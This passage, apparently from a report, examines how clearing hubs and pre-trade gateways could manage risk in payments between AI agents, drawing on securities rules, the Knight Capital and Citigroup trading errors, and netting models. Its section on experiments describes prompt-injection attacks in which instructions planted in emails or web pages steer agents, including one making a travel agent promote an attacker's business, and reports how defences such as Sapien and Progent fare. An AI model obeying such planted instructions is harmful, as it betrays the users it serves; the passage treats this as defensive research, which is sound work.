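| Metered data purchase | Clear unit, uncertain quality | Many small sales, sometimes with rival sellers | Usually a posted price |
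| Retail order | Good for branded goods, weaker for others | High for common goods | Competing shops' prices |
| Software task | A new specification each time | Few ready replacements | A quote for one job |
| Open-ended negotiation | Unknown until the parties agree | None | None |

Metered data fits standard terms best. If an agent buys 1,000 weather readings at 2 cents each, the terms can specify the place, time and unit of measurement, and the buyer can lose little more than $20 unless it acts on a false reading. But if each reading arrives within a second of payment, a CCP has almost nothing to guarantee or close out.

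A retail order stays open for longer. If an agent pays $900 for a laptop and the shop fails before delivery, a hub can look up another shop's price. If that price is $950, the buyer needs a refund and another $50. Chiu's laboratory order would be harder to standardise, because its terms would also have to cover purity. Return rights also differ by country. EU consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but US federal law gives no such general right. Credit default swaps had regional versions for a similar reason. Markit expected Europe to keep a clause on debt restructuring that North America was dropping, partly because bankruptcy procedures differed.

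A guarantee would be more useful for a three-week software task, which leaves the buyer exposed for much longer. Suppose an agent pays another company's agent $2,000 in advance to repair a payroll program, and the provider fails halfway through. The cost of finishing depends on whether anyone else can use the unfinished code. Standard terms could set the deadline and specify who runs the acceptance tests, but code can pass its tests and still calculate pay incorrectly.

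A committee could decide such disputes, as ISDA's committees do for defaults. But a decision about the payroll program would settle only one contract, rather than the thousands settled when a committee decides that a large company has defaulted, so the $2,000 job would have to bear the whole cost of the decision.

A hub cannot value an open-ended negotiation until it ends. Two agents might begin by discussing a supply of parts and finish with a joint delivery service or no agreement. The hub could carry and record their messages, and assess any contract they reached.

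### A common message is not a common obligation

Existing agent standards mostly cover communication. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI models a common way to use outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents built by different companies hand tasks to one another. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes how A2A works. An agent publishes a "card", a structured file listing its skills, its address and how other agents can prove their identity to it. Each task then gets an identification number and a status, such as submitted, working or waiting for input.

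A hub could use these fields to route and log the payroll repair, but they don't specify what counts as a repaired program, who pays if the repair fails or how long the buyer has to complain. AP2 and ACP don't define satisfactory work either.

Registries, which help agents find one another, have a similar limit. Singh and colleagues compare five systems, some of which come from their own institutions. Publishers in the central MCP registry log in through GitHub, a code-hosting service, and must prove they control a web domain to use its name. The registry stores descriptions and relies on other services for the security of the code. A2A cards can stay on their owners' websites. AGNTCY, a distributed directory, gives each record an address calculated from its contents, so nobody can alter the record without changing the address. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets a company manage agents in its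 own directory, and NANDA uses signed statements about an agent's abilities.

These methods can establish who made a claim and whether anyone has altered it since, but an agent with a valid signature can still be bad at repairing payroll software. Organisations also lack a settled way to identify each other's agents. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which other controls depend. In the Treasury market, according to a US Treasury timeline, some clearing members had to supply standard identifiers for the firms behind existing trades by February 2025, nearly two years before the first clearing deadline.

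There is a good case for waiting before standardising agents' obligations. The 2009 auction terms drew on auctions that dealers had already held, and dealers had been working with the Federal Reserve on processing problems since 2005. Agents from different companies have much less shared experience. A standard written now might set the wrong unit for a task or make one company's product design compulsory, and hubs would reject better arrangements for not fitting the standard.

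Waiting to agree on common terms also carries a risk, since a dominant platform could make its private terms the standard first. In credit default swaps, delay left a stock of old contracts that could become hard to trade. That problem would be smaller for agents, because a data purchase that lasts a second leaves no contract to convert, although companies would still have to update their software. Standardization could sensibly start with metered data, using common definitions of the unit, the delivery time and a failed request. Software tasks could wait until buyers and providers have settled enough disputes to know which terms they need.

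## Checks at the gateway before an agent's order goes through

Once orders have standard fields, a gateway can check each one against set limits before letting it through. Stockbrokers in the United States have had to do this since 2011 under the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). Before then, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's identity without any checks, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

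### What the market access rule requires

The broker with access to the exchange must run these checks, whether it trades for itself or lets a customer trade under its identifier. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), its controls must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block apparent mistakes, such as orders with an abnormal price or size and orders that seem to repeat earlier ones. Other checks enforce legal restrictions and keep out anyone the broker has not authorised. The broker's surveillance staff must also get immediate reports of completed trades.

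The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. Some brokers had accepted customers' assurances that the customers ran their own. The SEC objected that the broker takes on the immediate financial risk of every order, and that a customer in charge of the checks would be "policing itself". A broker may use software from an independent company or the exchange, but only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. It may assign some of the legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better. It remains responsible for those checks, and it cannot hand over the financial limits.

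At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work and document the review. Its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The rule does not set the limits, but SEC staff state in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker should be able to show why it chose each one. They also state that the rule covers all orders, whether a person types them or a computer generates them. An AI agent that buys US shares through a broker should therefore already face these checks.

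### Knight Capital's missing checks

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading in 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how, in late July of that year, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. A technician missed one server. It still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched this function on. The function used to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted them and never retested the rest.

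On 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders that customers no longer needed. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those servers run the old function too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

Knight had checks, but they came before the system that malfunctioned. It had no control that compared the orders leaving that system with those entering it, and no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block orders. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits and relied on someone noticing problems. Knight's systems also sent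 staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight had reviewed its controls, but the reviewers mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the order system itself failed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

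For agents, the final check has to come after the last piece of software that can create or multiply orders. If another program retries failed payments after an agent's purchase has passed the gateway, the retries have to go through the gateway too.

### Citigroup's 711 alerts

Citigroup's London trading firm had more checks in place on 2 May 2022, but a trader could click past most of them. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the system listed 711 alerts in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, 65 of the alerts were hard blocks, which a trader cannot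 override. The trader overrode the other 646, which were soft blocks.

The hard blocks removed $248 billion from the order. A second window showed the remaining amount, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. Later controls held back most of that, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. Citigroup lost $48 million.

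The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of such orders since 2013, but its London desk had none. The PRA found that one would have stopped the whole order. Two monitoring teams also failed to warn the trader in time. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### Eight steps for an agent's order

For agents' orders, the rule and these two failures suggest a procedure with eight steps. Several research systems already implement parts of it.

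1. Identity. The gateway checks the agent's signature and finds out which principal it acts for. It also has to reject old requests that someone has copied and sent again. *FST Pay*, a design for young people's payments, refuses requests whose time stamp is more than five seconds off.
2. Mandate. The gateway checks that the principal has authorised this kind of purchase from this seller. It should take the facts from the seller's signed checkout and ignore the agent's own description. The software in *TrustBound* (2026) rejects a signed $200 checkout that arrives with a separate claim that the price is $1.
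3. Single-transaction limit. The gateway refuses any order above a set amount.
4. Running total. The gateway adds the order to everything the principal's agents have already spent or committed that day, and refuses it if the sum is too high.
5. Rate limit. The gateway caps the number of orders per minute, which gives people time to notice a fault.
6. Duplicate check. In *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, each payment token works only once. But an agent could place the same order twice with two tokens, so the gateway should also compare the seller, item and amount.
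7. Human approval. Large or unusual orders wait for a person. In *FST Pay* (2026), a payment that needs approval stays suspended until someone signs it or time runs out. After Citigroup's experience, it makes sense to show the person a single total and a short reason for the delay.
8. Stop. Just before releasing the order, the gateway checks that nobody has halted the principal's agents, since approval may have taken hours. Some faults should trigger a stop automatically, and the agent must have no way to lift it.

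Suppose a company allows its agents to spend $100 on a single order and $5,000 a day in total, and a fault makes them place 400 orders of $50. Every order passes the single-order limit, so the gateway must also check the running total. Let *S* be the amount already spent that day, *P* the amount approved but not yet paid, and *a* the new order. The gateway approves the order only if *S* + *P* + *a* ≤ $5,000. If nothing has been spent or approved earlier that day, it approves the first 100 orders and refuses the other 300. The company spends $5,000 instead of $20,000, and a rate limit of ten orders a minute would spread the approved orders over about ten minutes.

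The total has to cover all the agents. If four agents each had their own $5,000 limit and each placed 100 of the orders, all 400 would go through. AP2 mandates can already include cumulative budgets and a maximum number of purchases, as *ActWithin* (2026) explains, but a budget in one mandate does not cap what other agents spend under their own mandates.

Simultaneous orders can cause another error. Suppose the agents have committed $4,950 and four $50 orders arrive together. If the gateway checks all four before recording any of them, each appears to fit the budget, but together they bring the total to $5,150. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step that other requests can't interrupt.

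Reserved money is hard to release safely. In *TrustBound*, if a task has reserved $300 of a $500 budget and someone then ends it, the $300 stays reserved because a payment may already be under way. This prevents overspending, but reservations for payments that never happen can use up the budget.

The way a gateway combines rules can also weaken a limit. Under *AESP*, an agent with several policies may act if any one of them allows it, so a permissive policy can override a strict one. AESP requires human authorisation for any change that widens an agent's permissions. A simpler mistake is to write a limit and never switch it on. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway for AI models that enables spending caps by default to prevent this.

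### Sums and judgment

A gateway can apply numerical limits reliably as long as its records are complete, but it cannot check whether the limits are sensible. Citigroup cut its hard limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million after the error. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment checks, includes a setting in which an agent may pay anyone up to $50,000, so a payment to a thief within that limit would count as correct.

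Deciding whether an order serves the principal is harder still, as Chiu's laboratory example showed. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sapien* that sending money is appropriate if the user asked the agent to refund someone, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. Because the action is the same in both cases, a fixed rule has to allow both or block both.

Sapien, a system built largely at Google, uses a separate language model to write a new policy for each task. This model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, so instructions planted in an email or web page cannot reach it. Ordinary software then enforces most of the policy. For a refund, the agent would have to read the transaction list first, and could then send only the matching amount to a sender on that list.

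This turns part of the judgment into a check that software can carry out. But Sapien does not check whether the request is right, so a user who asks to delete the wrong file will lose it, and a vague request produces a loose policy. Some questions are hard to settle with exact rules, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For those, Sapien sends a language model a narrow yes-or-no question, and the answer may be wrong.

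A gateway also misses harm that involves no transaction. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which planted instructions make an AI travel agent recommend the attacker's business in its final answer. The agent uses no tool to do this, so the gateway has nothing to block. If the user then asks for a booking there, the order will look proper.

### What experiments have found

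Most of the experiments test checks on an AI agent's tool calls in simulated tasks, where an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. AgentDojo is a widely used set of such tasks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives AgentDojo results for Progent, a system that checks every call against explicit rules. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Without an attack, task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the agent completed 61.3% of tasks with Progent and 54.0% without it, probably because blocking the attacker's instructions kept it on the user's task.

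Tiffany and colleagues set Sapien a harder test, in which they assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent and analysed whether the policy would permit any series of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. A plain list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. Agents using Sapien completed at most a few percent fewer tasks than unrestricted agents. But a hub that relied on such policies for long tasks would still leave 15–38% of these attacks possible.

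Wrongly blocked actions seem to explain only a minority of protected agents' unfinished tasks. Another system called *APEX* (2026), unrelated to the payment system, left the user's task unfinished in 813 of 5,486 attack cases. In 597 of those, it had not blocked anything the task needed. A mistaken block could be the cause in the other 216, about 4% of all attack cases.

In tests of *SecureClaw* (2026), helping the agent recover after a refusal and continue safely raised task completion by 16.0 percentage points on one benchmark and 26.7 on another, without letting more attacks succeed. SecureClaw's distributed checks took 148.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 15.4 for a simple policy lookup. Human approval would take far longer than either. The distributed checks would add about 15 seconds to the first 100 orders in the $50 example if the agents placed them one after another. That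 delay is negligible for ordinary shopping but could be a nuisance for an agent that makes thousands of tiny data purchases.

The benchmarks' scoring can make a gateway look worse than it is. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports 80 successful attacks under one policy. In 40 of them, the gateway refused every harmful call, but AgentDojo counts the attempt as a success. Another 36 were recommendations in the agent's text, three were hotel bookings that the policy failed to cover, and one was a software error. The tests also mostly involve one agent working for one user, so they provide little evidence about shared budgets or a hub serving many companies.

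### At the hub or at each firm

A firm that deploys agents could run all eight steps itself, and it knows the task better than a hub would. A policy like Sapien's depends on the user's original request, and sending every request to a hub would reveal a lot about the principal's business. But a firm that earns money when its agents buy things has a reason to set loose limits, and an attacker who takes over its systems might be able to switch the checks off.

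A hub would be more independent, and it could total the orders of agents that come from different providers but act for the same principal. But it can count only the orders that pass through it, so a principal with a $5,000 limit at each of three hubs could spend $15,000. Stockbrokers have the same problem when they trade on several exchanges with separate controls, and SEC staff expect them to coordinate those controls.

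The SEC's argument for exclusive control applies only partly to a hub. A broker has good reason to be careful because it takes on the financial risk of its customers' orders. A hub that guaranteed payment would be in a similar position, but one that only checked orders and passed them on would lose little by approving a bad one. It might even relax its limits to attract business. In that case, whoever bears the loss should set the limit, and the hub should enforce it. *SoK* (2026) describes blockchain tokens that already work roughly this way. The owner can approve an agent to spend up to a set amount, and the token's own rules enforce the limit.

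Refusing an order can also cause a loss if the hub has no record of which orders belong together. In May 2018, according to the PRA, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same moment to transfer a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase and split it in two, and the first part went through. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. A gateway could similarly approve an agent's flights to a conference but refuse the hotel booking.

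Regulators have yet to settle who answers for an agent's mistakes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance that regulators may struggle to identify a responsible party, and that the people responsible may struggle to exercise "meaningful human control". The warning does not prescribe checks for firms to run, but the UK trading rules that Citigroup broke require firms to have effective systems that prevent erroneous orders. Those rules would presumably apply if an AI agent placed the order. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated firm but extend some duties to AI developers and other suppliers, who may know of faults that the firm cannot see.

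Theory supports checking before an action instead of relying on monitoring. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, proves that detection cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that review cannot catch the irreversible action in time. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, but it is realistic for a payment that settles in seconds. The paper also shows that when many agents share one AI model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk of a common fault.

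A hub's rules could also fail for every member at once, since one bad update might let through all their mistakes. This is a reason to run checks at both the deploying firms and the hub, and the market access rule suggests how to divide them. The firms could run the checks that require knowing the principal and the task, while the hub could enforce hard limits on totals and rates that neither the agent nor its provider could change.

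## How novation and netting change exposures

Once a gateway has let an order through, one party usually owes another money. A hub can change who owes whom, and how much. Suppose company A owes B $100, B owes C $100 and C owes A $100. Each company has a $100 exposure to the one that owes it money, for a total of $300. Bilateral netting can't reduce this total, because no two of the companies owe each other. But if a hub takes over all three debts by novation, A owes the hub $100 and the hub owes A $100, and the same goes for B and C. Each company's debt to the hub then cancels against what the hub owes it, so nobody has to pay.

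Debts rarely match this neatly. Suppose A owes B $100, B owes C $80 and C owes A $60. The hub calculates each company's net position by subtracting what the company owes from what it is owed. A's net position is 60 − 100 = −$40, B's is 100 − 80 = $20 and C's is 80 − 60 = $20. The hub collects $40 from A and pays $20 each to B and C. Each debt is added once and subtracted once, so the net positions add up to zero, and the hub has exactly enough money as long as everyone pays.

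Without the hub, B could lose $100 if A fails before paying, and might then be unable to pay C. With the hub, the loss is at most $40 and falls first on the hub. Part of this reduction comes at the expense of A's other creditors, because C's $60 now reduces A's debt to the hub instead of going into A's bankruptcy for all its creditors to share.

Two debts can cancel only if they are in the same currency and fall due together. Courts also have to uphold the cancellation if one party goes bankrupt. Conway, Drehmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncovering FX settlement risk* that this is not certain for every counterparty or country. On an average day in April 2025, even bilateral netting cut the obligations between currency dealers and their counterparties from about $2.2 trillion to $337 billion, or by 84%. Netting reportedly reduces obligations more between dealers than between dealers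 and customers, who tend to trade in one direction.

### Netting without a guarantor

A hub can net debts without guaranteeing them. *TradeMech* (Aronoff, Townsend and Virza, 2026) compares the options using a chain in which A owes B $1 and B owes C $1. A CCP removes B from the chain, so A owes the CCP and the CCP owes C. If A fails, the CCP bears the loss that B would have borne.

Derivatives dealers also use compression, in which an algorithm searches many firms' contracts for ones that cancel out. In this example, compression would leave A owing C directly. C would then bear the risk that A fails, although C had chosen to deal with B. Because the firms have to agree to their new counterparties, compression may leave in place some debts that could have cancelled.

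Aronoff and Townsend's team designed TradeMech to net as much as a CCP does while leaving the risk with the parties who already bore it. The mechanism sorts debts into chains and circles and replaces each one with a single contract among all its members, who must commit in advance whatever they have to send. Suppose A owes B a dollar and B owes C a dollar. If A does not commit its dollar, the original contract between A and B comes back into force, and B still has to pay C. B therefore bears the loss, as it would have without netting.

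TradeMech works only for one or two kinds of interchangeable things, such as dollars and a particular bond. Agents' bills for data would qualify, so a hub could use TradeMech to net them without risking its own money. The companies would still have to judge whether their customers can pay, which a CCP largely does for them.

### When clearing one product raises exposure

Clearing can also undo netting that two firms already have. Suppose dealer A would lose $100 million on credit default swaps if dealer B failed, and B would lose $150 million on interest-rate swaps if A failed. If one netting agreement covers both products, only B is exposed, for $50 million. If a CCP then takes over the credit default swaps, they no longer offset the interest-rate swaps, and B's exposure to A rises from $50 million to $150 million. A also has a $100 million claim on the CCP, which its trades with other dealers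 may reduce.

Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, calculated when the gain from netting at the CCP makes up for this loss. Their model has *N* participants who all trade with each other in *K* classes of contract. The value of each pair's position in each class is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A participant is exposed to a counterparty only when its combined position with that counterparty is positive. If the combined position has standard deviation *s*, the expected exposure is *s*/√(2π), or about 0.4*s*.

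Without a CCP, a participant's position with each counterparty is the sum of *K* draws and has standard deviation σ√*K*. Across *N* − 1 counterparties, its expected exposure is

*E*₀ = (*N* − 1)σ√*K* / √(2π).

If a CCP clears one class, *K* − 1 classes remain with each counterparty. The participant's position with the CCP is the sum of *N* − 1 draws, one for each former counterparty, so the total becomes

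*E*₁ = [(*N* − 1)σ√(*K* − 1) + σ√(*N* − 1)] / √(2π).

Clearing helps if *E*₁ is less than *E*₀. Removing the common factors leaves

√*K* − √(*K* − 1) > 1/√(*N* − 1).

Multiplying √*K* − √(*K* − 1) by √*K* + √(*K* − 1) gives exactly 1, so the condition is the same as *u* < √(*N* − 1), where *u* = √*K* + √(*K* − 1). Adding *u* and 1/*u* gives 2√*K*. Since *u* + 1/*u* rises with *u* once *u* is at least 1, the condition becomes 2√*K* < √(*N* − 1) + 1/√(*N* − 1), and the right-hand side equals *N*/√(*N* − 1). Squaring both sides gives

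*K* < *N*² / (4(*N* − 1)).

For ten participants the limit is 100/36, or about 2.8 classes. With σ = 1 and two classes, clearing one of them removes about 1.49 of exposure between participants and adds 1.20 of exposure to the CCP, so the total falls from about 5.08 to 4.79. With four classes, clearing one still adds 1.20 but removes only 0.96, because much of its exposure was already netted against the other three. The total rises from about 7.18 to 7.42. In large markets the limit is close to *N*/4, so clearing one class lowers average exposure if participants outnumber classes by at least about four to one.

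The result depends on the classes being equally risky. Cont and Kokholm, in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives* (2013), dropped that assumption along with the normal distribution, and found that under realistic parameters the gain from multilateral netting outweighs the loss of bilateral netting. If the cleared class makes up most of the risk, the CCP has much more to net. The effect also depends on correlation. When a dealer with a gain on one product tends to have a gain on the other with the same counterparty, the two positions seldom offset each other, so separating them gives up little netting.

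Duffie and Zhu's model also leaves out collateral and the possibility that one failure causes another. It treats a dollar owed by the CCP as no safer than a dollar owed by a dealer, although a well-funded CCP should be much less likely to fail. The model measures the size of exposures before collateral, so a market could have larger exposures and still suffer smaller losses. If a single CCP clears every class, clearing always reduces exposure because there is no bilateral netting left to lose. Splitting the classes among several CCPs gives up some of this benefit.

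### Markets with a few large dealers

In practice, a small firm may trade with two or three large dealers and nobody else. Garratt and Zimmerman (2015), in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?*, extended the condition to such markets. Let *S* be the number of counterparties that a participant has, and let E stand for the average over all participants. Clearing one class lowers average exposure only if

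√*K* + √(*K* − 1) < E[*S*] / E[√*S*].

In Duffie and Zhu's case, everyone trades with everyone else, so *S* is always *N* − 1 and the right-hand side is √(*N* − 1).

Garratt and Zimmerman then applied the condition to a scale-free network, in which a few participants have very many links. They built it by adding participants one at a time and connecting each newcomer to both ends of a randomly chosen existing link, so participants with many links tend to gain more. As the network grows very large, the right-hand side approaches 2.17. The left-hand side is already 2.41 with only two classes, so clearing one class raises average exposure unless it is the only class.

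The increase is only about 3% for two classes, but it is concentrated in particular firms. A participant's expected exposure drops only if √*S* is greater than 2.41, which requires at least six counterparties. In the large network, one participant in seven has that many, and half have only two. Clearing therefore reduces expected exposure for the big dealers but raises it for most small firms.

In large scale-free networks, clearing reduces the variance of exposures even though it raises the average, so a cautious participant could still prefer it. According to *Centralized netting in financial networks* (Garratt, 2016), a later version of the work, clearing that lowers the average always lowers the variance too, provided participants differ in how many counterparties they have, but clearing can also lower the variance without lowering the average. A regulator might therefore have reason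 to require clearing if dealers worry too little about extreme exposures, even when the dealers would not set up a CCP themselves.

The results are better for another common structure, in which core dealers all trade with one another and the remaining firms trade only with some of the core dealers. Garratt and Zimmerman assumed that a tenth of the participants are in the core and that each outside firm has a 10% chance of a link to each core dealer. Clearing one class of several raises average exposure in networks of up to 93 participants, and also raises the variance in networks of up to 29. It lowers both in networks above a certain size, which depends on the number of classes.

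### Counting agents, classes and debts

In a market of AI agents, *N* has to count principals, because an agent has no money of its own and its principal defaults when it fails to pay. Suppose ten companies run 100 agents each. Counting agents would give *N* = 1,000 and a limit of about 250 classes, so clearing almost any single service would seem to help. Counting companies gives the earlier limit of 2.8, since adding agents does not add counterparties whose debts could offset each other.

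A class is a set of obligations that the hub takes over together, such as all bills for metered data. Suppose A's agents owe B $3,000 for data, while B's agents owe A $2,000 for computing time. If the companies have agreed to net their bills, B's exposure to A is $1,000 and A has none. A hub that clears only data would leave B with a $3,000 claim on the hub and A with a $2,000 claim on B. Unless B also owes other companies for data, this would raise the companies' combined exposure from $1,000 to $5,000. The hub could avoid this increase by clearing both services, since both bills are in dollars.

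Other obligations cannot cancel at all. If A's agent has promised B an analysis of sales figures and B's agent has promised A a hotel booking, neither promise reduces the other, even if both are worth $100. Novation would still be possible, but the hub would then owe both the analysis and the booking, and would rely on A and B to supply them. If the three companies in the circle owed services instead of money, the hub would be responsible for all $300 of work. The hub could net these promises only after converting them into money, for instance by setting damages for a missed booking.

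Duffie and Zhu also assume that each participant is as likely to owe money as to be owed it. This is reasonable for dealers, who take both sides of many trades. But a weather-data company is almost always the creditor of the agents that use it, so its claims have nothing to cancel against, however many agents there are. Clearing would change who owes the company money but would not reduce the amount.

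Buyers using x402 pay before they receive the data, so there is no unpaid bill for a hub to net. The buyer still depends on the seller to deliver, and *A402* (2026) points out that the intermediaries that submit x402 payments to the blockchain do not check whether the seller has delivered. Netting payments cannot reduce this exposure, because the seller owes data rather than money.

### How often agents' payments run both ways

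Current records suggest that netting would do little for agents' payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on Coinbase's Base blockchain over 280 days to June 2026. The network scored 0.025 on a reciprocity scale where 0 means no more return links than chance would produce and 1 means that every payment link has a return link. About a fifth of the payments went to recipients that never paid anyone, and hardly any money passed along chains of companies. The network looked like a set of separate stars, each with many wallets paying one recipient.

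But these payments are a poor guide to what agents would do in a real market. In 85% of them, the payer and recipient were the same wallet or belonged to a linked group of wallets, often with a common source of funds. Some of this may be ordinary bookkeeping by companies that manage wallets for customers, but much of the money went back to where it started. Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone from outside payers to services in the main public catalogue, although some of the other payments may have been genuine too. That is too little trade to tell whether companies' agents will eventually buy from one another in both directions.

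Some research methods would also hide such trade. *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agent marketplaces, treats buyers and providers as separate groups, so a company that both buys and sells appears as two unrelated parties. This is harmless for rating sellers, but a hub that kept its accounts this way would miss the debts that cancel each other out.

Ordinary trade between companies is more promising for netting. *Beyond Invoice Volumes* (2026) covers about 750,000 invoices among 75,000 firms from 2012 to 2023. Its measure of reciprocity peaked at 0.633 in 2022, but it weights each link by value, so it is not directly comparable with the x402 score. That year's data covered only 3,743 firms, and across the whole period the largest 1% of invoices made up 81% of the value, so a few big trading relationships could account for the peak. Even so, some firms evidently owe each other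 large sums at the same time. If their agents took over the ordering and kept the usual credit terms, a hub could net those debts.

### Batches or instant settlement

Netting takes time because opposite debts have to build up before they can cancel, and until then every creditor risks not getting paid. Suppose a data service charges a tenth of a cent per request and handles 10,000 requests a second, earning $10 a second. Its customers will owe it up to $600 if they settle every minute, $36,000 if they settle hourly, and $864,000 if they settle daily.

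Instant settlement removes this credit, but it requires cash. In the circle of three companies, batch netting lets everyone settle without any money. With instant settlement, if they pay one after another, one company needs $100 to start, which the others can then pass on. If all three payments fall due at once, each company may need its own $100. A company whose agents make thousands of purchases a day would have to keep enough money in their wallets to cover the busiest moments, even if it earned as much as it spent by the end of the day.

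The failure of Bankhaus Herstatt showed banks how dangerous a short gap between payments can be. German authorities closed it at 3:30 in the afternoon on 26 June 1974. Its trading partners had already paid it German marks in Frankfurt that day and were waiting for dollars in New York, where Herstatt's bank then stopped making payments on its behalf. Conway and colleagues recount that other banks began to hold back their own payments until they had confirmation of the incoming ones, and that cross-border payments came to a halt.

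The remedy in currency markets is payment versus payment, in which a system releases both currencies or neither. In April 2025, it covered 36% of the $14.2 trillion that dealers settled on an average day. Some of these systems also net payments, so participants need less cash without risking the full value of each trade. Payment versus payment protects only that value. If the other side fails, a bank selling marks for dollars keeps its marks but still has to get the dollars elsewhere, possibly at a worse price.

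For an agent's purchase, the equivalent would be to release the money only when the service is delivered. *A402* proposes a design that ties payment to the running of the service. This is harder than exchanging currencies, because a payment system can easily confirm that dollars have arrived but, as with the payroll program, may be unable to check whether the work is correct.

In *Bajillion*, O'Grady and Policharla (2026) propose a compromise for payments of a fraction of a cent. They expect millions of short-lived agents to buy from thousands of long-lived services, so there would be few opposite debts to cancel. They batch payments to avoid recording each one on a blockchain, which can cost more than the payment is worth.

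An agent using Bajillion first deposits money. With each purchase, it signs the running total it has paid that seller, and the company operating the system countersigns to promise that the seller will get the money. The agent doesn't need to remain available after that. At the end of each period, the operator submits the totals, a committee checks them, and the blockchain records the new balances. A thousand purchases by one agent from one seller become a single entry.

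The deposit protects sellers from agents that run out of money, and the signatures stop the operator from taking more than an agent approved. But a dishonest operator could leave out a payment. The seller can prove this afterwards, which halts the whole system and lets everyone withdraw their last recorded balance, but the seller does not get the missing payment. O'Grady and Policharla let each seller decide how much to leave outstanding before waiting for the next record. They mention that an operator could set up an insurance fund, but their design does not require one. They call the design clearing, but it lacks a CCP's promise to pay. If the operator recorded balances once a minute, the data service in the earlier example could still lose $600.

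### Which agent markets would gain

A hub would reduce exposures most among companies whose agents both buy and sell on credit, in the same currency and with many counterparties. Trade in spare computing time could work this way if companies sold capacity when their own demand was low and bought it when demand was high. With 50 such companies all trading with one another, Duffie and Zhu's limit is about 12.8, so clearing computing time alone would lower average exposure even if they also traded 11 other equally risky services. Settling several times a day would keep outstanding amounts small while still leaving some time for debts to cancel out.

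Netting would help shopping agents very little, because consumers buy from shops and rarely sell to them. It also would not help with prepaid data purchases or one-off software jobs, because the buyer's risk is that the seller fails to deliver.

Central clearing could increase the exposure of a small company that trades several services with two large platforms. In Duffie and Zhu's model, the company's expected exposure rises by about a fifth if it nets two equally risky services with each platform and a hub then starts clearing one of them. A clearing mandate for such companies would work better if it covered all the money they and the platforms owe each other, or if it left their existing netting agreements alone.

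## Guarantees, margin and loss sharing when an agent fails

Netting reduces what members owe, but someone still has to cover the remaining debt when a member can't pay. A CCP decides in advance who that will be through its default waterfall, which draws on pools of money in a fixed order, moving to the next only when the previous one has run out.

### Who pays first

Suppose a member fails and the CCP loses $30 million closing out its contracts. The CCP first uses the member's initial margin, say $12 million, and then the member's $2 million contribution to the default fund. EMIR requires CCPs to start with these two, as *What do central counterparties default funds really cover?* (2016) explains. The CCP next uses some of its own capital, here $3 million, and then the other members' contributions to the fund, according to *Central Counterparty Risk* (2012). If the other members had paid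 in $18 million, they would lose $13 million of it.

A loss of $45 million would exhaust the fund and leave $10 million uncovered. The CCP would then call on the surviving members for more money, which they usually commit to provide when they join. If that were not enough, the CCP itself could fail. *Central Clearing Valuation Adjustment* (2015) considers this very unlikely, partly because a central bank would hardly let it happen.

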